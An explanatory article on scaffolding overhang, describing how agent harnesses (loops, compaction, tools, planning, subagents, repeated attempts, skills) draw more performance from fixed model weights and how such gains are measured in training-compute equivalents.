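# Scaffolding overhang: how much more released AI models can do with better harnesses

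## What a harness is, and what it means for ability to be left unused at release

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. After a version of the model is released, its weights stay fixed and are the same for every user. For most practical work, another program has to write the model's instructions, run the commands it outputs, store notes between steps and determine when the job is finished. This software is the harness (many authors say "scaffold"), and anyone with access to the model can rewrite it long after release. Scaffolding overhang is the extra ability that rewriting the harness brings out of unchanged weights.

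*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) quotes the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness more exactly, as the software layer between the model and its environment. This definition excludes the weights, the training data and whatever the agent is working on, such as a codebase. The paper divides the harness into eight components. Four affect what the agent can do: planning, context and memory, tools, and standing instructions. A sandbox and permission rules limit what it may do, and the last two components check its results and keep a long run going through retries and timeouts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counts six components and writes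 an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, of model and harness. The notation is useful because M can stay the same while H changes.

### The agent loop

A single call to a model is one exchange. Text goes in, text comes out, and the weights keep no trace of it. To get an agent, a programmer puts that call inside a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, and its core fits in a few lines:

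```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
repeat:
    if history is too long:
        history = shorten(history)
    output = model(history)
    if output is a final message:
        return output
    result = run(output)        # the harness carries out the action
    history = history + [output, result]
```

In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The harness starts the history with its instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model first outputs a request to run a shell command that prints the file. A model cannot run commands, so the harness runs it, adds the command and the file's contents to the history, and calls the model again with the full history. The file is now part of the input, so the model can output an edit next. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message to the user with no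 tool call.

The history grows with every round, but a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, is limited. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request, enough to fill the window. Once the history passes a set length, Codex therefore compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. The harness of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, makes the same length check after each tool result.

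Only one line of the loop uses the weights, and a user can edit all the others. The user can improve the instructions or change the tools. The harness can save notes to a file and load them into a later session's history, which is all that "memory" means for a model that retains nothing between calls. It can run the loop five times and keep one result. Instead of stopping at the first final message, it can run the project's tests, add any failures to the history and continue the loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists more of these decisions, including how the harness recovers from failures and when it must stop.

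### The definition, and why a measurement is a floor

Take one model, one set of tasks and two harnesses: the best that anyone had when the model came out, and the best that anyone has found since. Scaffolding overhang is the difference between the two scores. If S(w, h) is the score of weights w in harness h on those tasks, then at a time t after release

```
overhang(t) = S(w, h_t) − S(w, h_0)
```

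where h_0 is the best harness at release and h_t the best by time t. A model that solved 30% of the tasks at release and solves 40% in a later harness has an overhang of 10 percentage points. The figure cannot be negative, because the old harness is still there to use, and over time it can only stay level or grow.

Overhang is harder to measure in real cases. CyberSecEval 2 tests how well models find and exploit software flaws. In its first results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are errors that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. With a new harness from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. The 66-point difference between 5% and 71% may overstate the overhang, because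 the model might have scored well above 5% at release with the best harness then available. Getting a model to show its best performance is called elicitation, and the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach is the elicitation gap. Part of the 66 points may be an elicitation gap that a more careful tester could have closed at the time with existing methods.

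The later score can also be wrong, but only by being too low. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success proves the model can do the task in that harness, but a failure proves much less, since another harness might have turned it into a success. They add that there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its best. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that there will always be another way to raise a score, so a tester has no clear place to stop. If the score at release is sound, the overhang recorded at any date is therefore a lower bound on what the weights would yield in harnesses that do not exist yet.

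"Unused ability" is also an imprecise term. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that can add, and that can multiply once a prompt explains, with worked examples, how to do so using addition. The prompt may have revealed an ability the model already had or supplied a new one, and according to the paper there is no clear method for telling which. The two-score definition counts the gain either way, which is right for measuring what users will be able to do with a released model. But it is a bad guide to what the weights contain, particularly in extreme cases. A harness that included a complete chess program, for example, would make any model a strong chess player.

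### Why the spending has to be stated

Both scores also depend on how much computation the tester allows, usually measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A loop can stop after a few thousand tokens or run for millions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government, and its paper *More compute, more capability* treats ability as a function of inference compute, the computation used to run a model. If the score is still rising with compute when the test stops, that alone makes it a lower bound. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

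*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind those findings, tested six models in one simple harness on five benchmarks, with token limits far above the usual ones. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens a question. The study allowed 5 million, and scores kept improving well past the usual limit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within the usual token limit.

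A comparison of harnesses may really be a comparison of spending. Gertler and colleagues describe a case in which the same model received the same prompt twice. Working as a single agent, it took 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game. In a fuller harness with several agents, it took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working one. The improvement may have come from the better harness or from the extra $191. Comparing scores alone can also make harnesses look more alike than they are. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

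A useful statement of overhang therefore gives the budget behind each score, and ideally compares the harnesses twice, once at equal spending and once with each allowed as much as it can use. It should also state the rules on attempts. In one of the two conditions that McFadyen and colleagues tested, the harness reported to the model after each submission whether the answer was right, which is feedback that someone with an unsolved problem often can't get.

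### Better harness, more compute, further training

Three things can improve a model's results after release, and writers often don't distinguish between them. "Post-training enhancement" covers all three. Leopold Aschenbrenner's term "unhobbling" means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, and it includes both harness work and further training.

A better harness changes the code and text around the model, while more inference compute keeps the same code but allows more rounds of the loop, longer reasoning or more attempts at the same task. In practice, the two depend on each other. Without compaction, a loop has to stop when the context window is full, even if there is compute left to use. Ten attempts are of little use to someone who cannot tell which of them worked, so extra attempts require adding a checking step to the harness.

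Further training changes the weights (w in the definition), so the resulting score belongs to a different model. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, accordingly excludes fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) from its definition of scaffolding. If a developer quietly updates a model under the same name, the weights change too, and comparing scores from before and after the update can't reliably show the effect of a harness. The division of work between model and harness also changes from one release to the next. Guo and colleagues describe how developers now train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights by having models practise in interactive environments. A new model may therefore do in a bare loop what its predecessor could do only in an elaborate harness.

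The three kinds of improvement are worth distinguishing because they are not equally available. Anyone who can send text to a model and pay for the replies can write a better loop or let the loop run longer. Further training requires either the weights, which the public has only for open-weight models, or a fine-tuning service that the developer has chosen to sell. All three can be converted into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement), but that unit does not measure how available each one is.

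### AutoGPT and "The Agency Overhang"

People began to worry about this in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and on 30 March the game designer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* (2023), GPT-4 listed the tasks needed to reach the user's goal, put them in order and carried them out, with plug-ins for web browsing and other access. An external memory kept a record of progress, which GPT-4 used to correct itself and add tasks. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared at about the same time. AutoGPT soon became the top project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

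Zvi judged that it had achieved almost nothing. It got distracted, got stuck in loops and left things half done, and the favourable reports were mostly about market research and other jobs that GPT-4 could do without it. Zvi still expected better memory, focus and tools to follow quickly, even if the models did not improve, and thought the tinkering would soon show what was hard for the model itself and "which things only require the right scaffolding".

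Jeffrey Ladish named this worry in *The Agency Overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong dated 21 April 2023. "Overhang" was already a term for hardware, meaning computing power available for software nobody has written yet, and another forum post, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, used it similarly. Ladish claimed that GPT-4 was already superhuman in several respects but poor at carrying out long plans. He also claimed that it had considerable latent planning ability, which a program could draw out by splitting the work into parts, such as reading and writing memory or judging whether the last step had succeeded. Someone might close that gap quickly and with little computing power. A developer who had tested the model without such a program would then have tested the wrong thing. Ladish said he did not know how far GPT-4 could go. His overhang is also broader than the one defined above, because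 either new training or new scaffolding could close the gap.

Zvi and Ladish agreed on the danger but not on what to do about it. Zvi wanted people to build agents straight away, while the models were weak, so that capable agents would arrive gradually and give warning. Ladish thought a rush to build agents would only make things worse, and wanted developers to stop training stronger models until researchers understood the existing ones. The better course depends partly on how much a harness can add to a fixed model. If it can add a lot, early experiments reveal the gains while the stakes are low, but they also show every user of a released model how to make it more dangerous.

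The general idea has held up better than its predicted timing. According to AISafety.info, some people expected scaffolding to bring very rapid progress, perhaps even human-level AI, but it had not. McAteer (2026) writes in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that engineers noticed agents starting to work only around Christmas 2025, but cannot say whether better models or better harnesses made the difference. AutoGPT did leave ability unused. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The later model GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks in AutoGPT and 21.5% in a harness written for the benchmark. In 2023, Ladish also raised the possibility that a model would improve its own scaffolding, but did not expect much from it because models programmed so much worse than people. Coding agents now write parts of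 their own harnesses. It has become hard to check how much unused planning ability GPT-4 had, because OpenAI removed the model from its API on 23 October 2026 and outsiders can no longer use the API to run it in a modern harness.

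## How a harness gets more out of the same weights

AutoGPT's harness already had tools, an external memory and a task list in 2023. Researchers have since started to test such parts separately, switching one on or off while keeping the weights and the rest of the harness the same. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models on two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified (500 real problem reports from GitHub) and Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks). *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a minimal agent and added parts to it. Both studies found parts that help in one setting but do nothing, or do harm, in another.

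### Tools and their interface

The model acts only through the tools that the harness runs for it. The smallest useful set is a single command line, which lets the model do almost anything on a computer. Larger sets add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. These add few new actions, but they change the feedback the model gets. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the editing tool rejects changes to a file that the model has not yet read. After each edit to a Python file, the harness also checks for syntax errors and adds any it finds to the result, so the model can fix a typo immediately rather than after a later test fails.

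A tool set fails when it does not match the calls a model learned to make in training. When Fan and colleagues left Nemotron-3 30B, a small Nvidia model, with only the command line, it kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its runs ended after such a call. Its success rate on SWE-Bench was 25.2% with the full tool set and 10.2% with only the command line. For Mistral Medium 3.5, removing the extra tools cut the SWE-Bench score from 68.6% to 45.4% but raised the Terminal-Bench score from 37.1% to 43.8%. That rise amounts to six tasks and could be chance, but it is plausible because the model already did most of its Terminal-Bench work through the command line.

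### Memory and compaction

The compaction method that takes the least compute replaces the text of old tool results with a short stub. Another method, which takes more compute, has the model summarize the oldest part of the run. Fan and colleagues' fullest version uses stubs once the history fills 60% of the usable window, and summaries if it still exceeds 85%. It always keeps the original task and the latest turns word for word.

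Compaction mainly stops runs from ending early. With a context window of 32,000 tokens and no compaction, 79% of SWE-Bench runs overflowed the window and failed. Compaction prevented every overflow and raised the success rate by an average of 36 percentage points. With a window of 128,000 tokens, only 9% of runs overflowed, and the gain shrank to under 3 points. With compaction, the models did much the same things in the same order as without it, but they got far enough to edit and test the code.

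A stub or summary may drop a detail the model needs later. To address this, Fan and colleagues saved the full text in a file and gave the model a tool for fetching it. The tool did not improve accuracy, and in 36 of 64 settings the model never used it.

Some harnesses also keep notes between tasks. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports that switching off the memory of past episodes lowered the average score from 83.1 to 77.3. Keeping the memory but replacing the specialized rules for updating it with a generic procedure lowered the score more, to 73.4. How a harness decides what to record may therefore matter more than whether it has a memory at all. Whether a harness keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns also affects scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

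### Planning

The planning part of a harness gives the model a tool for writing a task list. The harness stores the list outside the history and adds the current version to every input, so compaction cannot remove it. In Hu and colleagues' version, the model can mark only one item as in progress, and the harness inserts a reminder if the list has not changed for several rounds.

The list stopped many Nemotron-3 30B runs from ending early. Without it, 69% of the model's SWE-Bench runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28% with it. For the two strongest models in Fan and colleagues' study, the list mostly saved money. It cut costs on SWE-Bench by about 30% because the models spent fewer turns rechecking finished edits. Their success rates fell by 2 percentage points or less, which is within the range of chance. If a model writes a bad plan, however, the harness will repeat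 it in every input.

### Subagents

A subagent is a second agent loop with its own empty history. The main agent writes a job description, the harness starts a new loop with it, and only the final report comes back. *Harness^2* (2026) describes the subagent as the only one of its eight harness parts that adds another context window. A subagent can read thousands of lines of search results without filling the main agent's history. But the subagent starts without any context that the job description omits, and the main agent loses any findings that the report omits.

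*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of sharing information among copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model. The agents worked for 12 hours on automatically scored tasks. Teams of ten agents that posted their results to a shared forum, with no manager, averaged 79.0 points on a machine-learning task, while the best of ten agents working alone averaged 69.1. On all three tasks compared, teams in which a manager agent assigned the work and collected the reports did worse than the same number of agents working alone. Workers in these teams had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it.

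When Wang and colleagues increased a single forum team from 64 to 100 agents, its score fell on all four tasks they tried, although they had only one to five runs at each size. Agents on a forum copy the best solution posted so far, which helps a small team but leaves a large one with many versions of the same idea.

### Repeated attempts and the checker

A harness can also run the whole loop many times and keep one result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

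```
1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.02, k = 100:   1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87
```

A model that gives the right answer 2% of the time will produce at least one right answer in 87% of batches of 100. The harness needs a checker to find it. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. A batch of 100 contains on average 2 right answers and 98 wrong ones, and the checker accepts both right answers and 4.9 of the wrong ones, so only 29% of accepted answers are right. If the checker accepts just 0.1% of wrong answers, 95% of accepted answers are right.

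The table assumes that the harness makes up to 100 attempts and returns the first answer the checker accepts.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Chance that the harness returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 84% |
| 5% | 29% | 29% |

With the poor checker, a thousand attempts would do no better than a hundred, because nearly every batch already contains an accepted answer and most of those answers are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used a programming benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs worked. More of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited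 attempts. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, and more of the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that the benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on having a good checker. With tests to check each attempt, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of GitHub problems in one attempt and 56% in 250. On mathematics questions without a checker, another model produced at least one right answer to 98.4% of the questions in 10,000 attempts. But picking the most common answer, or having a separate scoring model choose, was right only about 41% of the time, hardly better than with 100 attempts.

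The formula also assumes that every problem has the same success rate, which is rarely true. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the correct version, which calculates 1 − (1 − p)^k for each problem and then averages the results. A model with an average success rate of 2% might solve every problem 2% of the time, in which case 100 attempts would solve 87% of them. Or it might always solve 2 problems in 100 and never solve the others, in which case more attempts would add nothing. One of Brown and colleagues' results is close to this second case. A small Google model solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems in one attempt. If every problem had had that success rate, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them, but the model solved only 7.1%.

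Many tasks have a score to improve instead of a right answer, such as making a program run faster. If the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the expected best of N attempts is, for large N, approximately

```
μ + σ √(2 ln N)
```

Because the square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, going from 10 attempts to 100 adds only about one standard deviation to the expected best score. It is often better to use the same computation to raise the mean. Wang and colleagues did this by running ten forum teams of ten agents and keeping the best team's result, which beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On one task, formalizing a mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Longer runs helped much less. On the one task where they varied the length, an agent averaged 52.0 points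 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The best way to divide the computation may be into a few sessions of moderate length. On a packing puzzle in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat both one long session and ten short ones.

A harness can also choose between single actions. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn and a second model pick which to carry out. This raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 5–10%. Because the harness runs only the chosen action, the method works on a user's own computer, where copying everything many times and discarding all but one copy would be impractical. But some of the gain may have come from the second model being stronger. The models that proposed actions solved about 47% and 73% of the tasks by themselves,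 while the models that chose between them solved 82% and 88%.

### Errors over a long task

Repeated attempts work on whole runs. Tests and other checks can also catch errors during a run, and over a long task their effect multiplies. If a task has 20 steps and each goes right 95% of the time, then the chance that all of them go right is

```
0.95^20 ≈ 0.36
```

If the harness catches and repairs half of the errors, each step is in effect 97.5% reliable, and

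```
0.975^20 ≈ 0.60
```

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked how long a task can be before the success rate drops below a chosen level s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the answer is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, that is 14 steps when p is 95% and 28 steps when p is 97.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a model can complete, so a simple check after every edit can help more than the small gain in per-step reliability suggests.

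The calculation assumes that each step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that any unrepaired error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a very simple task. They gave the model a list of words, each paired with a number, and at every turn it had to look up a word's number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best one, answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy fell as the history grew longer, even when the researchers had corrected every answer in it, so scores on short tasks overestimate performance on long ones.

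Accuracy fell further when the researchers put wrong answers into the history. Models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones, and larger models had the same problem. Models trained to reason before answering did not, and removing old turns from the input reduced the effect in the others. This matters for the 60% figure because a harness that repairs an error but leaves the failed step in the history may make the next error more likely. The errors that a harness misses also aren't a random half, since a test that overlooks one kind of mistake will overlook it every time.

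### Skills and written instructions

Harnesses also contain instructions for doing the work. Some are in every input, and the rest are often in skills, which are folders of instructions for one class of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material. At the start of a run, the harness shows the model only the name and a short description of each skill. If the model outputs a request to load one, the harness adds the full instructions to the history. A harness can therefore offer many skills without using much of the context window on those the model hasn't loaded.

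A skill does nothing if the model never loads it, and the model may not follow it even when it does. Gertler and colleagues point out that written guidance is only more text in the input, so a check that must always happen has to be in the harness code. Choosing the right skill is also difficult. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that scores dropped as agents had to pick their own skills and then search for them in a large collection. In *SkillSeek* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.2% of tasks with hand-picked skills and 40.1% when it had to search among 34,000. Many public skills may not help even if the agent finds them, since 39 of 49 for software work made no difference to the pass rate.

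### Adding the parts one at a time

Hu and colleagues measured how much these parts help, both individually and together. They started with mini-SWE-agent, which has little more than a loop and a command line, and built a version called NanoHarness in which each part can be turned on or off separately. They tested it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. In each task, the agent can run a finished program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The score depends on how many tests the new program passes. The minimal agent scored 42.88 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.14 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

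| Part added to the minimal agent | Score change, Qwen | Score change, DeepSeek | Change in input tokens, Qwen | Change in input tokens, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Subagents written for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| Compaction | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

Planning gave small gains with both models. Skills also helped both, DeepSeek more than Qwen. Adding general subagents for roles such as requirements analysis, architecture design and test writing lowered both models' scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that coordinating the subagents took effort and that the documents they produced did not fit the task.

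Different conditions may explain why compaction hurt performance in Hu and colleagues' tests but helped in Fan and colleagues'. Fan and colleagues found large gains where the window was small and most runs would otherwise have overflowed. Hu and colleagues allowed 350,000 tokens before shortening the history, so there was probably little overflow to prevent. Rebuilding a program also depends on remembering many small details of its behaviour, which compaction can delete. Runs with compaction ended much sooner, averaging 62 steps instead of 104 with Qwen and 54 instead of 142 with DeepSeek.

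With every part switched on, NanoHarness scored 50.25 with Qwen and 51.35 with DeepSeek, about 1 to 2 points below the commercial harness Claude Code. The total gain is smaller than the sum of the gains from file tools and specialized subagents, so the parts' benefits overlap to some extent. The full version also includes the two parts that lowered scores on their own, so a better combination may exist. Extra token use explains little of the gain. Input tokens rose by 16% with Qwen and 7% with DeepSeek, and output tokens by 38% and 13%, although tool calls roughly doubled.

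Judging by the records of individual runs, the better harness changed how the agent divided its effort. When rebuilding jq, a program for processing data files, the minimal agent ran the original program 133 times to study its behaviour, used up its budget and passed 25% of the tests. With NanoHarness, the agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. When rebuilding calcurse, a calendar program, the minimal agent looked at the original only 3 times before it started writing and passed 62%. With the full harness, the agent looked at it 45 times first and passed 75%.

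These component tests cover two models and one kind of task. In a wider comparison of complete harnesses, Hu and colleagues found that an elaborate harness helped stronger models less than weaker ones at fixing bugs, but more at building programs from scratch.

### Revealed ability and supplied ability

Some of these gains come from ability the model already had, and others from knowledge somebody put into the harness. Fan and colleagues' compaction tests are the clearest example of the first kind. With a 32,000-token window, Nemotron-3 550B solved 6.4% of the SWE-Bench problems without compaction and 58.4% when it replaced older history with its own summaries. The harness contained nothing about the bugs and only helped the model work within its context limit.

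At the other extreme, the harness in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) stores rules describing the side effects of actions in its test environment, which the tools do not report. Without those rules, the share of tasks the agent completed safely fell from 75% to 40%. Better prompting could not have drawn the rules out of the weights, because they were facts about one particular environment.

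Skills are harder to classify. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills written or chosen by people. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues rejected any skill that contained the solution to a test task, so the gain came from general know-how. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7 points), which fits the idea that the skills supplied knowledge scarce in training data.

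They also had three of the agents write their own skills before starting, and these agents did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. Some of the skills were wrong but stated confidently. The result is some evidence that the know-how wasn't already in the weights, because if it had been, writing it down might have been enough to bring it out. The test isn't conclusive, however, because the agents never found some of the skills they had written, and writing skills took effort away from the tasks.

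A model can do better if it gets feedback. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Luna write a skill, look at how an agent using it performed in scored trial runs, and revise it. The finished skills produced a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people. The same model wrote the skills and did the tasks, so the know-how came from the trial runs rather than from a stronger model or a human expert. Someone with an automatic test for a task may therefore be able to do without an expert, but will have to pay for the trials.

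The best practical way to tell ability the harness reveals from ability it supplies is to try the harness on kinds of task its author never saw. The tester freezes the harness, chooses the new tasks, and runs the model on them with and without the part being tested. The gain should disappear if it depended on knowledge of the old tasks, and remain if it came from removing a general obstacle. The new tasks must present the same obstacle, or the test will mislead. Compaction, for instance, would look useless on short tasks, however general it is. A gain that carries over is strong evidence of revealed ability but not proof, because it may come partly from general advice that was new to the model.

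A second check is to change the model. If a much weaker model scores almost as well in the same harness, most of the performance comes from the harness, as it would if the harness contained a chess program. In Bhandari and colleagues' method, using the same model to both propose and choose actions would show how much of the gain depended on the stronger model.

By this standard, it is still partly unclear where NanoHarness's gains come from. File tools are general and probably reveal ability the model already has. The specialized subagents, which were the most valuable part, studied how the original program behaves, fed the same inputs to both programs to compare the results, and reviewed the work before submission. They suit ProgramBench very closely, and Hu and colleagues did not test them on other kinds of task. Programmers know these methods well, and a recent model could very likely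 describe them if asked. But Hu and colleagues judged that this task called for them, and somebody would have to make that judgment again for a different kind of task.

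## Measuring the gain in training compute, money and time

Hu and colleagues' full harness added 7.37 points to Qwen's score on ProgramBench, and the skills that Li and colleagues tested added 16.6 points on *SkillsBench*. We can't tell from these numbers which change improved the model more. A point is a share of one benchmark's tasks or tests, and a small improvement will add many points if many of those tasks or tests were only just too hard for the model. Some benchmarks don't count right answers. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ask how 10% greater accuracy on a set of mathematics problems compares with 10% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

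Even on one benchmark, the value of a percentage point depends on the starting score. A rise from 94% to 95% removes a sixth of the remaining errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth. Researchers have therefore tried to convert harness gains into units that are comparable across scores and benchmarks.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as the unit, because more of it improves scores on most benchmarks. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an enhancement. In principle, the calculation has four steps:

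```
1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C.
   Its score without the enhancement is p.
2. With the enhancement, a model trained with the same C scores p*.
3. Estimate C', the training compute at which a model
   without the enhancement would also score p*.
4. Compute-equivalent gain = C' / C
```

Suppose a model scores 40% in a simple harness and 55% in a better one. If a model in the simple harness would need five times the training compute to score 55%, the better harness gives a fivefold gain in training compute.

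The third step is the hard one, because nobody trains a new model just to find C'. Davidson and colleagues instead looked for published results in which a smaller model with the enhancement outscored a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests with questions about facts, mathematics and dates.

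```
Training compute of Toolformer:   1.5 × 10^22 operations
Training compute of GPT-3:        3.1 × 10^23 operations

3.1 × 10^23 / 1.5 × 10^22 ≈ 21
```

The gain on those tests is therefore above 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times its compute, so the gain is above 7. On translation, Toolformer did not improve significantly even though it could call a translation system, so the gain is about 1.

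Toolformer's gain over GPT-3 can't be attributed to a harness alone. Fine-tuning changed Toolformer's weights, although this took only about 0.1% of the compute used for the original training. The two models also come from different families, so they differ in more than size and tools. Some of the gain is arithmetic done by Toolformer's calculator, which GPT-3 didn't have.

Where no suitable pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes fitted a curve. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds d points, and each further tenfold increase adds the same again, then an enhancement worth g points has a gain of

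```
10^(g/d)
```

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts to answer, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, with an estimated ten times the training compute. An agent called LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent, so its gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400. Because g/d is an exponent, small errors in it can change the gain a lot. If the tenfold increase in compute had added 20 points instead of 15, the gain would have been about 89. Davidson and colleagues call the figure of 400 very uncertain. A similar calculation on one mathematics benchmark gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, and they conclude that scores probably don't grow in a straight line.

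### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five classes: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing between solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the gains they could estimate were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. The table gives at least one example from each class.

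| Enhancement | Class | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Inference compute, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Above 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | Prompting | Above 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 |
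| LATS agent | Scaffolding | Above 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 |
| Trained checker that picks from 100 answers | Choosing solutions | Above 26 on one mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | About 5 on science, above 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Only the enhancements without fine-tuning show how much more a model can do with its weights fixed. Davidson and colleagues cover two other scaffolding methods in detail, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel, but did not have enough data to estimate a gain for either. Their numerical evidence on scaffolding therefore comes from one agent, LATS.

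### The price of the LATS result

LATS treats a programming problem as a tree of possible solutions. At each step, the model proposes five continuations and reflects on each. The harness runs the code, uses the results to estimate which branches are promising, and continues from those. With a maximum depth of eight steps, proposing and reflecting on five continuations per step takes 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times the inference compute of a single answer.

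On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 running in LATS outscored GPT-4 prompted with only a few examples. OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model. The common estimate was that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much as GPT-3.5, and the figure of more than 10 for the gain depends on that estimate.

A developer pays for training once but for inference on every problem, so the value of this exchange depends on how many problems there are. Suppose the smaller model took compute T to train and uses q to answer one problem. A model trained with 10T might use 3q per problem. For n problems, the smaller model in LATS needs less compute overall as long as

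```
80qn < 9T + 3qn
  qn < 0.12T
```

LATS uses less total compute if plain answers to all n problems would use less than about 12% of the smaller model's training compute. A research group with a few hundred hard problems is far below that limit, but a company with millions of daily users may pass it. The calculation also changes if the larger model is already on sale, because a customer doesn't pay for the 9T directly and is choosing between 80 calls to a small model and one call to a large one.

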